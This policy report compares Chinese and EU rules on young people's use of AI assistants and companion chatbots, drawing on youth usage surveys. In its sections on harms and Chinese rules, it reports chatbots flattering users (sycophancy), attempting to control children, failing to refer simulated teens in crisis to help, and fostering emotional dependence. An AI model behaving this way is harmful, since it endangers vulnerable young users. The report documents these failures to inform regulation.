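# How China, the EU, the UK, Australia and US states regulate young people's access to generative AI

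## Why do governments single out young people's use of generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Most people use it through a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation. Since 2025 governments have written rules for what chatbots may do with users under 18, how companies must identify those users, and what pupils may do with AI at school. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and a number of US states have taken different approaches. Some rules are in force, some have passed but do not apply yet, and some are proposals.

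Governments treat children separately partly because children took up generative AI so early, and partly because they had so little protection before. Most chatbot makers set a minimum age of 13 in their terms of service but rely mainly on users to give their real age, as Olunrewaju notes in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*. Parents often cannot fill the gap because they do not know what their children are using. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and their parents. When a child had used an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT, 85% of parents knew, but only 43% knew when the child had used an app that offers an artificial friend or partner.

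### Assistants and companions

Much of the law depends on the difference between general assistants and companion chatbots. A general assistant is a chatbot for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or the Chinese service Doubao. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship with the user. On companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai, users talk to characters made by the company or other users, including romantic partners and anime figures. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes these characters as having distinct personalities and tending to flatter and affirm users.

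The distinction between AI assistants and companion apps is hard to maintain in practice, because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation, and children use both for personal matters. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as getting mental health advice or just having someone to chat to. The figure for companion apps was 45%, though Herbert and colleagues suspect that some children were reluctant to say. Assistant users were more likely to want personal advice (46%, against 28% of companion users), while companion users were more likely to chat, role-play or flirt (43%, against 28% of assistant users). However, that comparison includes only 77 companion users, and about a fifth of each group had talked to the chatbot about their feelings.

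Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as one. Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, reported in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Among Australians aged 13 to 17, Herbert and colleagues found 10%. The countries and dates differ, but the definition probably explains most of the gap. The American survey counted ChatGPT or Claude whenever a teenager used it as a companion, while the Australian researchers counted only apps that companies market that way. A law that used the narrow definition would leave out the product that children use most, but the broad definition would cover nearly every chatbot.

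### How many young people use them

The Australian survey most clearly separates companion use from assistant use. eSafety found that 79% of the children surveyed had used an AI assistant or companion, and 8% had used a companion, which would be about 200,000 children nationally. The 8% is more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers recruited children through their parents on a commercial online panel, and a child who was hiding a companion app had a reason not to report it.

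Several recent surveys cover the United States. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers. Common Sense Media ran two surveys that include children as young as 9. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers only AI, while *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the group's research arm, summarises a wider media census. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of pupils in schools by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation. The main UK sources are *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, and *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025), from the online safety organisation Internet Matters.

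| Source | Who and when | Any use | Use for company or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 1,950 aged 10–17, Feb–Mar 2026 | 78% an assistant | 8% a companion app; 54% of users for any personal or social purpose |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 1,458 aged 13–17, Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% a chatbot | 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media | US, 1,204 aged 9–17, Mar 2026 | 67% a chatbot | 37% of AI users to discuss feelings or personal problems |
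| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, 1,211 aged 9–17, published Oct 2026 | 65% in free time | no figure |
| NPR, on the JED survey | US, 5,500 aged 9–17, published Oct 2026 | 90% a chatbot | nearly two-thirds, alongside schoolwork |
| Ofcom | UK, 3,426 aged 8–17, Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | 56% any AI | 11% of AI users as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |
| Internet Matters | UK, 1,000 children, published July 2025 | 64% a chatbot | 35% of users say it is like talking to a friend |

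The figures in the last column range from 8% to nearly two-thirds, but they can't be read as a trend because the surveys measured different things. The 8% counts only apps marketed as companions. JED's figure combines companionship with turning to a chatbot when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, so it includes a pupil who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin her grades. Pew asked only about emotional support, and a year earlier. Some of the gap must be real growth, but nobody can say how much. None of these surveys covers China. For continental Europe, LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) describes a study by the research network EU Kids Online, which found children aged 9 to 16 in 20 countries using generative AI for homework, searching, games and social media.

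The most important finding for the law is that many children under the official minimum age of 13 have used chatbots or companions. In the American media census, 36% of 9-year-olds and nearly half of all children aged 9 to 12 had used one, even though the terms of service already set that limit.

### The harms that lawmakers cite

Sexual content comes up first in most of these debates. Among the Australian children who had used a chatbot of either kind, 4% said it had shared nude images with them, and 5% of the teenagers had encountered pornography or sexual chat. Herbert and colleagues found that one in five users had had some kind of potentially harmful interaction, including sexual content, hateful remarks, bullying and attempts by the chatbot to control the child. Common Sense Media asked a vaguer question and got a similar result. It found that 17% of American chatbot users aged 9 to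 17 had seen something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult.

Advice on suicide and self-harm is rarer and far more serious. It became a political issue through the deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had confided in chatbots. Their parents sued the companies behind the chatbots. One suspected mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, which is dangerous when the user describes a wish to die. In October 2025 eSafety formally questioned four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. All but Character.AI admitted that they did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a conversation.

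Researchers have also found safety failures when testing the products. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, cites an evaluation in which testers presented companion chatbots with simulated adolescent crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and referred the supposed teenager to help in 10%. In a second test, from 2025, researchers ran moderation systems, the filters meant to catch dangerous exchanges, over conversations between young people and generative AI. The best system missed roughly one risky interaction in three. Neither test shows how often conversations turn dangerous, and the 80% figure may not apply to ChatGPT because it comes from companion chatbots.

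The evidence on emotional dependence is less clear. In the Common Sense Media survey of AI use, 42% of daily users said that a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard, and 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. JED found that young people who turn to AI when distressed report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. But Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use adds to the distress or distressed pupils seek out AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux thinks both happen, based on preliminary data. Results from the media census suggest that dependence is not widespread, since only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, and only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

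Another concern is the effect on learning. In studies reviewed by Saha and colleagues, some children copied out generated stories, some asked for complete answers before trying a problem, and quiet pupils asked their teachers even fewer questions once AI was in the classroom. McClain and colleagues found that one in ten American teenagers does all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and that 59% think cheating with AI happens at their school at least somewhat often. Common Sense Media found that 28% of children who use AI for homework every day struggle to start or finish it without AI. Here too, the cause is unclear, because children who already find it hard to concentrate use AI more for schoolwork.

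### What a ban would take away

People who oppose bans can cite the same surveys. The most obvious benefit is homework help. About a quarter of all American teenagers told Pew that chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% said they were of little or no help. Among the Australian users, 12% had wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing, and 10% had wanted to talk without being judged. A chatbot had at some point made 85% of these users feel something good, though 47% had also felt something bad.

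Companion apps are harder to defend, but there is some evidence of benefits. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed extracts from young people's real Character.AI conversations to eight parents and 13 specialists in developmental psychology. Both groups saw some value in rehearsing relationships and learning about boundaries, as long as the exchange suited the user's age. Roughly two in five American teenagers who had used companions said they had applied in real life what they had practised, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a school boards' summary of the 2025 survey. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts and did not test whether their skills had improved.

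In Australia, 27% of gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse teenagers had used an AI companion, against 8% of straight ones, in a sample of only 96. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some may be looking for understanding they don't find offline. Sexually diverse teenagers were also more likely to report harmful interactions. A ban would therefore affect them most, both by removing something they need and by protecting them from harm.

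### Four kinds of rule

Governments have options besides a ban. They can regulate who may hold an account and from what age, how companies check age, and what a product may say or do with a young user, for instance by forbidding sexual role play or requiring referral to a crisis line. Education authorities and schools decide what pupils may do with AI in lessons and homework.

These rules depend on each other. Under Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes, in force since 9 March 2026, a companion service must either stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit material or use appropriate age checks to keep children away from it. A company that chooses the first option has little need to know users' ages for that purpose. Account limits, however, work only as well as the age checks used to enforce them.

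Age assurance is any method of finding out whether a user is above or below a given age. The weakest form is self-declaration, in which the user types in a birth date or ticks a box and nobody checks it. Age verification relies on a document or an official record. Age estimation is a guess from a face or another physical trait. Age inference is a guess from behaviour, such as what the user writes and when. It runs in the background, so a child may never notice it. China also has real-name registration, which ties an online account to a phone number or national identity number. Once a company believes a user is under 18, it may switch the account to a minor mode, a restricted version of the service.

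### Two children, two products

This report compares the rules country by country using two imaginary children, aged 12 and 15. Each opens a general assistant for help with homework, then downloads a companion app and picks a romantic character.

Without any new law, very little prevents a 12-year-old or a 15-year-old from using generative AI. The 12-year-old is too young for most assistants but can get in by entering an earlier birth year. In the Australian survey, 64% of children aged 10 to 12 had used an assistant and 6% had used a companion. The 15-year-old may use most assistants under the companies' own terms but is too young for many companion apps. Six of the 11 that Herbert and colleagues named, including Replika and Chai, were for adults only, though a false birth date was usually enough to get in.

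For each child and each product, lawmakers have to decide whether the child may have an account, how the company would learn the child's age, and what the chatbot may say. Schools also have a say when the chatbot is used for homework. Few people would stop a 15-year-old from getting help with an essay or defend a romantic chatbot for a 12-year-old, but a 12-year-old using a chatbot for homework and a 15-year-old with an artificial girlfriend or boyfriend are harder cases.

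## What does China require of AI services that minors use?

In China, companies may not offer romantic chatbots to a 12-year-old or a 15-year-old, but both may use a general assistant for homework. The government introduced these rules in stages, and the main ones are all in force. Chinese law treats everyone under 18 as a minor and gives some extra protection to children under 14.

### The rules before 2026

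The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead internet regulator, have been in force since 15 August 2023. They cover every service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in China, including both companion chatbots and general assistants such as Doubao. The only clause on minors, in Article 10, requires providers to take "effective measures" to keep underage users from becoming overly dependent on the service or addicted to it.

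The 2023 measures do not define dependence, say what steps providers must take to prevent it or set a minimum age. Providers must publish whom their service is for, which leaves any age limit to each company. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, call the dependence clause vague and say that no enforcement followed. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the drafters removed fines from the final version, leaving warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service as penalties.

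China already had much stricter rules for video games. Since 1 September 2021, game companies may let minors play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. According to Ungovr, a database of laws, every player also needs an account under a real identity, linked to a national anti-addiction system, and companies may not allow guest play. The 2023 clause on AI includes neither a fixed time limit nor a state identity check.

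Minor mode lies between these two extremes. The Independent's *China seeks to limit children to two hours a day* reported that in August 2023 the CAC proposed that phones and apps should offer the mode with daily limits of 40 minutes for children under eight, one hour for those aged eight to 15 and two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds. The CAC issued its final guidelines for device makers, apps and app stores on 15 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CAC guidelines for mobile device manufacturers*. In April 2025 a national standards committee added technical requirements, including one-click activation, parental controls and age-based app filtering. Companies have to offer the mode, but Singer and Sheehan describe it as something that parents can turn on, so children whose parents never do so may go without it.

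The legal basis for real-name registration also predates the 2026 rules. The CAC's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, voices or video, took effect on 10 January 2023 and require providers to verify users' real identities. Regulations on protecting minors online, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 1 January 2024. According to Mok (2023), in *State Council, Regulations on the Online Protection of Minors*, online services must require minors' true identity information. China Justice Observer adds that a guardian may supply it instead.

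The CAC has also proposed rules on when a platform has so many underage users, or so much influence on them, that it must take on extra duties, according to MLex's *China draft defines which platforms, AI services face extra minors-protection duties*.

### Which services the 2026 Measures cover

The Interim Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services are China's first rules specifically for AI that keeps people company. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July 2026.

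The State Council had called for faster development of companion apps, and the Measures themselves encourage uses such as care for children and company for the elderly. But officials were also watching the American lawsuits against Character.AI and the Italian penalties against Replika. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, cited both when he explained the draft, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) mentions a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven Chinese provinces, in which more than 20% tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to talking with people.

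Article 2 defines an anthropomorphic interaction service as one that uses AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care, company or support. According to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the Measures only if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A study app whose tutor character comforts a pupil every evening could therefore be covered. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) consider continuity the decisive test, so in their view the rules cover long-term emotional company but not a single exchange with a customer service bot.

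The December 2025 draft had no list of exclusions and was not limited to continuing interaction. Singer and Sheehan pointed out in February 2026 that nearly every public chatbot imitates human conversation, and that most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. They doubted that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on all of them, because that would damage China's competitiveness in AI. The CAC did narrow the rules in the final text by adding both limits. This was the most important change for minors, because it keeps an assistant that a child uses only for homework outside the rules on parental consent and parental controls.

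The boundary is still unclear when a child starts to treat a general assistant as a friend. Just Security notes that the Measures leave much of that judgement to providers. The companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao responded in roughly the same way, removing the characters that users had created and leaving the assistant unchanged. In the law journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the definitions and say that the Measures do not settle who counts as a provider. They also argue that the rules identify vulnerable users too crudely and should take a person's mental state into account.

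Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write China's technical standards, has proposed a more exact test, which Singer and Sheehan describe. An exchange would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions:

- the system is actively recognising the user's emotions;
- what it recognises changes its replies;
- it answers in a consistently empathetic style.

Under this test, an assistant that noticed a pupil was upset and softened its answer would qualify, which would bring much of the general-assistant market back within scope, at least for some conversations. Hong's test is only a proposal. The standards committee had asked for contributions to a standard on the subject by February 2026, and in late July Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute still listed supporting standards as work to be done, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the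 Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Measures cover foreign companion apps. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that they probably don't, because they don't mention providers abroad. But 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought the draft's similar wording could cover services offered from outside China. The 2023 measures do expressly apply to foreign services, and the CAC can have technical measures taken against services that break them.

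### What companies may not offer to minors

Article 8 bans services from producing obscene material, encouraging or glorifying self-harm or suicide, or verbally abusing users of any age. For minors, it also bans content that could cause extreme emotions, teach them bad habits or lead them to copy unsafe behaviour. This wording is broad enough that a cautious company might block a sad story. Separate rules on content that may harm minors, in force since 1 March 2026, also cover sexually suggestive material, according to Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary from the state newspaper People's Daily.

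Article 8 also bans catering excessively to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction. This rule, which protects adults too, is unusual because it covers the chatbot's relationship with the user, so a chatbot could break it without saying anything obscene or dangerous. It is unclear how much a regulator would have to prove. City-Yuwa's translation reads as if a service must both induce dependence and damage the user's real relationships, while Just Security treats either as enough. Article 10 bars providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal of their services.

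Article 14 bans providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships, even with a parent's consent. This clearly covers a virtual boyfriend or mother, but a "best friend" character is harder to classify because the Measures do not specify what counts as intimate.

Other anthropomorphic interaction services remain legal for minors. Only children under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian to use them. Every such service must have a minor mode with periodic reminders of reality and options for limiting time. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of how their child uses the service, block particular characters and restrict spending. Unlike the gaming rules, Article 14 does not set a time limit in minutes, and it leaves families to decide how strictly to set the controls.

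Article 17 requires providers to get a parent's or guardian's consent before processing the personal information of a child under 14, and to audit their handling of all minors' data. Article 16 forbids them to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, unless another law allows it. Chinese privacy law classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so their chats get more protection than those of older minors.

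### How far the law demands identity checks

Article 12 requires providers to have users register and give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 14 requires providers to take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting their privacy. Once a provider identifies a minor, it must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures set by state rules. It must also give the user a way to complain about a mistake.

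The Measures do not define what makes a measure effective. Latham & Watkins refer to "mandatory age verification mechanisms", but the text requires companies to identify minors without specifying a document check, a face scan or any other method. The older real-name rules fill part of that gap. In practice, according to Just Security, users register for companion apps with a phone number, an identity number or both. Neither proves who is using the app, so a child can register with an adult's details. The gaming rules run every account through one national system, while the AI rules leave companies much more freedom to decide how thoroughly to check users' ages. On the day the Measures took effect, the privacy policy of ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang still described age verification only as something the platform "may" require.

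Checks on parental consent can be just as weak. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, a national standard suggests asking a child under 14 for a guardian's mobile number, then sending that number a message for the guardian to answer. This confirms only that someone replied, so a child with access to a second phone could probably give the consent alone.

### Reminders and crises

Article 18 requires providers to remind every user to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, although some summaries, including Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, connect this reminder to users who seem addicted. A 15-year-old may dismiss the reminder and continue, unless a time limit in minor mode stops the conversation. Providers must also give users who show signs of dependence a separate, prominent notice that AI wrote what they are reading. When a user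 asks to leave, the provider must end the conversation and may not keep talking to hold them there.

Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly indicates self-harm, suicide or another threat to life, the provider must provide help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies to major financial losses. For a minor, this is the strongest protection in the Measures because it brings in a person who can reach the child. It is also the one most likely to discourage a teenager from confiding, especially if the problem is at home. The company may call an emergency contact instead of a guardian, but the text contains no exception for a child who is afraid of their parents. The protection also works only if the number given at registration is real.

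### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final version is stricter than the draft about intimate relationships with minors and looser on several points that would have been expensive for the whole industry.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final Measures, in force since 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
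| Services covered | Any emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction; question-answering, work and learning tools without it are outside |
| Virtual partners for minors | Legal with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Other companion services for minors | Guardian's consent up to 18 | Guardian's consent up to 14 |
| Virtual relatives | Banned for elderly users | Banned for minors |
| Clear risk of suicide | A human operator takes over; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact | Provider gives help and contacts guardian or emergency contact |
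| Deleting a minor's chats | Guardian may request it | User may do it; no separate right for guardians |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only |
| Fines | None | RMB 10,000 to 200,000 |

Critics had objected to several of the provisions that the final Measures dropped. Singer and Sheehan cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger who suddenly enters a private conversation about suicide could make matters worse. Companies would also have needed enough staff to step into these conversations. Geopolitechs had asked what should happen if a parent orders the deletion of a 16-year-old's years of conversation with an AI companion and the teenager objects. The final Measures avoid that dispute by letting the user decide. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the CAC would soften or remove the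 consent rule for training data, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations.

### Supervision and penalties

Chinese regulators supervise anthropomorphic interaction services mainly through reports that companies write about themselves. A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches a service or adds companion features, when new technology substantially changes the service, when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, and when there are risks to national security or the public interest. The report goes to the CAC's provincial office and must cover crisis handling, the protection of minors, complaints, the number and ages of users, and how long they spend on the service.

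The user thresholds are low for the Chinese market, where Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. But under the wording of Article 22, a small companion app that launched before July 2026 and has added nothing since may not need an assessment until it reaches a user threshold.

Provincial offices review the reports on paper each year. They can order a company that skipped an assessment to carry one out, and inspect its premises if necessary. The Measures do not require the CAC to approve a service before launch. App stores come closest to doing this, because they must check an app's assessment and its algorithm filing, a registration that older rules require. They must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, so an app with no report should never reach most phones. The weak point is the content of the reports. Just Security observes that the assessment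 has no separate heading for emotional dependence, the harm that the Measures were written to prevent, which would show up only indirectly, for example in the data on hours of use.

Article 30 sets the penalties. Where another law already punishes the breach, the authorities apply that law. Otherwise they first warn or publicly criticise the company and order it to correct the problem, and they can make it stop registering new users. If the company refuses to correct it or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000 (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). If the breach endangered someone's life or health and caused harm, the fine is between RMB 100,000 and RMB 200,000 (up to about US$30,000).

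Fines of this size are trivial for ByteDance, and even a start-up might treat them as a business expense. An order to stop the service would end a companion company's income. The milder order against new registrations could quickly hurt a young app, and removal from the app stores has a similar effect. The three largest companies had withdrawn their user-made characters by the day the Measures took effect, when the most they risked in fines under Article 30 was RMB 200,000. That suggests they were worried about suspension or their wider relations with the regulator, though they also have other reasons to avoid a scandal involving children. Parents can complain to the company, but the Measures themselves give them no right to sue.

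### The two children in China

The 12-year-old may use a general assistant for homework. The 2026 Measures do not apply as long as the assistant only helps with schoolwork. The 2023 measures do apply, so the company must try to prevent overdependence, and under privacy law it needs a parent's consent to handle the child's data. The Ministry of Education's guidelines also govern what the child may do with AI for school. The 15-year-old can use the same assistant without a parent's consent. If either child begins to confide in it every night, it is unclear whether the stricter 2026 Measures would apply.

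If a company provides the romantic character to either child, the company breaks the law, not the child. Both children may use a companion app for something less intimate, such as practising English with a character. Only the 12-year-old would need a parent's consent, but the company would have to put both in minor mode. All of this depends on the company knowing their ages. If the 15-year-old signs up with a parent's phone number and the company fails to notice, the app will offer the same virtual girlfriend or boyfriend it offers adults.

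## What does European Union law require?

European Union law sets no minimum age for using a chatbot and, unlike China's, does not specifically ban romantic characters for minors. Young users' protection comes from three general laws: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). All three are in force, though some duties under the AI Act and the DSA do not apply yet. In September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rules specifically about children and chatbots. These will not be binding until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt them.

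### The AI Act's two rules for chatbots

The AI Act applies to both general assistants and companion chatbots, whatever the size of the company. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age. To prove a breach, a regulator must show that the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, and that this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

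A companion that persuaded a lonely 13-year-old to stop eating would probably meet that test. If the same child talked to it for three hours every night, the harm would be much harder to prove. Lawmakers did not write the ban with human relationships with AI in mind, as Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies must give the notice by the first interaction and need not repeat it, whereas Chinese providers must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine. The notice probably does little for a 15-year-old with a virtual girlfriend, who already knows that the girlfriend is software.

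Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the German children's charity DKHW. Lawmakers then agreed to delay part of it, and member states' representatives confirmed the compromise text on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The text delays the duties for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in education, to December 2027 and August 2028. The ban on AI that exploits children's vulnerability and the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI keep their original dates.

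### The age of digital consent

The GDPR contains the closest thing the EU has to an age limit. Under Article 8, children can consent to an online service using their personal data without a parent's approval from the age of 16, but member states may lower that age to 13. Belgium chose 13, Austria and Italy 14, and France 15, while Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands kept 16. Below the national age, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that the consent came from the parent.

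This rule has a large gap because it applies only when the company relies on consent. The GDPR lets companies process data for other reasons, such as to fulfil a contract with the user. A chatbot maker that can justify its processing in one of these ways does not need a parent's consent under Article 8. Regulators can dispute the justification, as Italy's data protection authority did in its cases against Replika and OpenAI. Article 8 also does not regulate what a chatbot may say to a child once a parent has agreed.

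### Italy's rule and other national limits

Italy closed much of that gap with Law 132 of 2025, its national AI law, in force since 10 October 2025. Children under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian both to use AI and for the related data processing. Users aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves if the company explains it in a way they can easily understand. The access rule applies even if the company relies on a legal basis other than consent to process data under the GDPR.

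The Italian rule covers both homework assistants and companion apps, and in that respect it is broader than China's 2026 Measures. However, Italian parents can approve a romantic character, which Chinese parents cannot do. The Italian law does not specify how companies must check consent or set a separate fine for those that ignore the rule, so enforcement will probably depend on the data protection authority.

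Other governments have concentrated on social media. The European think tank interface describes an op-ed in which 21 ministers from 13 member states called the existing framework for protecting children insufficient. A national age limit for social media could keep a child away from a chatbot inside Snapchat or Instagram, but it would not affect ChatGPT's own app or a separate companion app.

### Which chatbots the Digital Services Act reaches

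The DSA mainly regulates services that carry other people's content. Since February 2024, Article 28 has required all online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Micro and small enterprises are exempt, which in EU law generally means companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Some makers of companion apps may be small enough to be exempt.

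In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines on how platforms can meet this duty. The guidelines are more than 60 pages long and suggest making minors' accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) treats everyone under 18 as a minor.

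In the guidelines, the Commission also recommends that chatbots built into a platform should not start automatically, that the platform should not push minors to use them, and that users should be able to turn them off easily. It does not consider self-declaration a suitable form of age assurance. It recommends age verification for the most dangerous material, such as pornography, and accepts age estimation for some lesser risks. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

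Whether a separate chatbot app counts as an online platform is harder to decide. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and, at their request, makes it available to the public. Ordinary chatbot conversations stay private, so they do not meet this definition. But the AVP Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, notes that chatbots may count as platforms if users can share content publicly.

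By that reasoning, Character.AI has a good chance of qualifying, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. An app that gives each user one private companion probably does not qualify, although it may be more intimate. The protection the DSA gives children therefore depends on how an app distributes content, which has little to do with how attached children become to it.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

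In September 2025, *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) still described standalone chatbots as being in a regulatory grey zone. The Commission removed some of this uncertainty on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

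The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with extra duties to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates, including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has not settled the status of the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the assessment would cover a 15-year-old's search for a crisis line but might not cover the same user's conversation about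 feeling hopeless.

The designation also does not bring ChatGPT under Article 28, because that article applies to online platforms and search engines are a separate category. The guidelines on minors therefore do not apply directly to ChatGPT as a search engine. However, the DSA lists age checks and parental controls among the measures for reducing risks on very large services, so the Commission could still press OpenAI to adopt them.

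### What the Commission has proposed

The European Parliament was the first EU institution to call for an age limit on AI companions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that a parliamentary committee wanted a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with younger teenagers allowed access if a parent consented. The full Parliament backed that age in *Protection of minors online* (2025), a non-binding resolution of 26 November 2025.

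The Commission did not follow this advice on chatbots. Its draft KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, limits when children can open accounts on some social media and video-sharing services. Children under 13 generally could not have an account, 13- and 14-year-olds could have a restricted account supervised by a parent, and those 15 and over could open their own. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents a single age as a way to replace differing national rules.

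There would be no such ban for chatbots. Parents would use parental controls to manage access for children under 13. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions whether that is enough and asks why the Commission treats AI companions more leniently than social media. She cites a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, in which 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents of children that age put the figure at 26%, and parental controls will do little if parents don't know their children use AI. Only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with AI.

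Article 14 of the draft also regulates the design of chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to:

- avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before launch and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, keep monitoring them afterwards.

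These duties would apply equally to companions and general chatbots, so a company would gain little by calling its companion an assistant. The draft would also reverse the usual position on age by requiring companies to treat every user as a minor unless age assurance had shown that the user was an adult.

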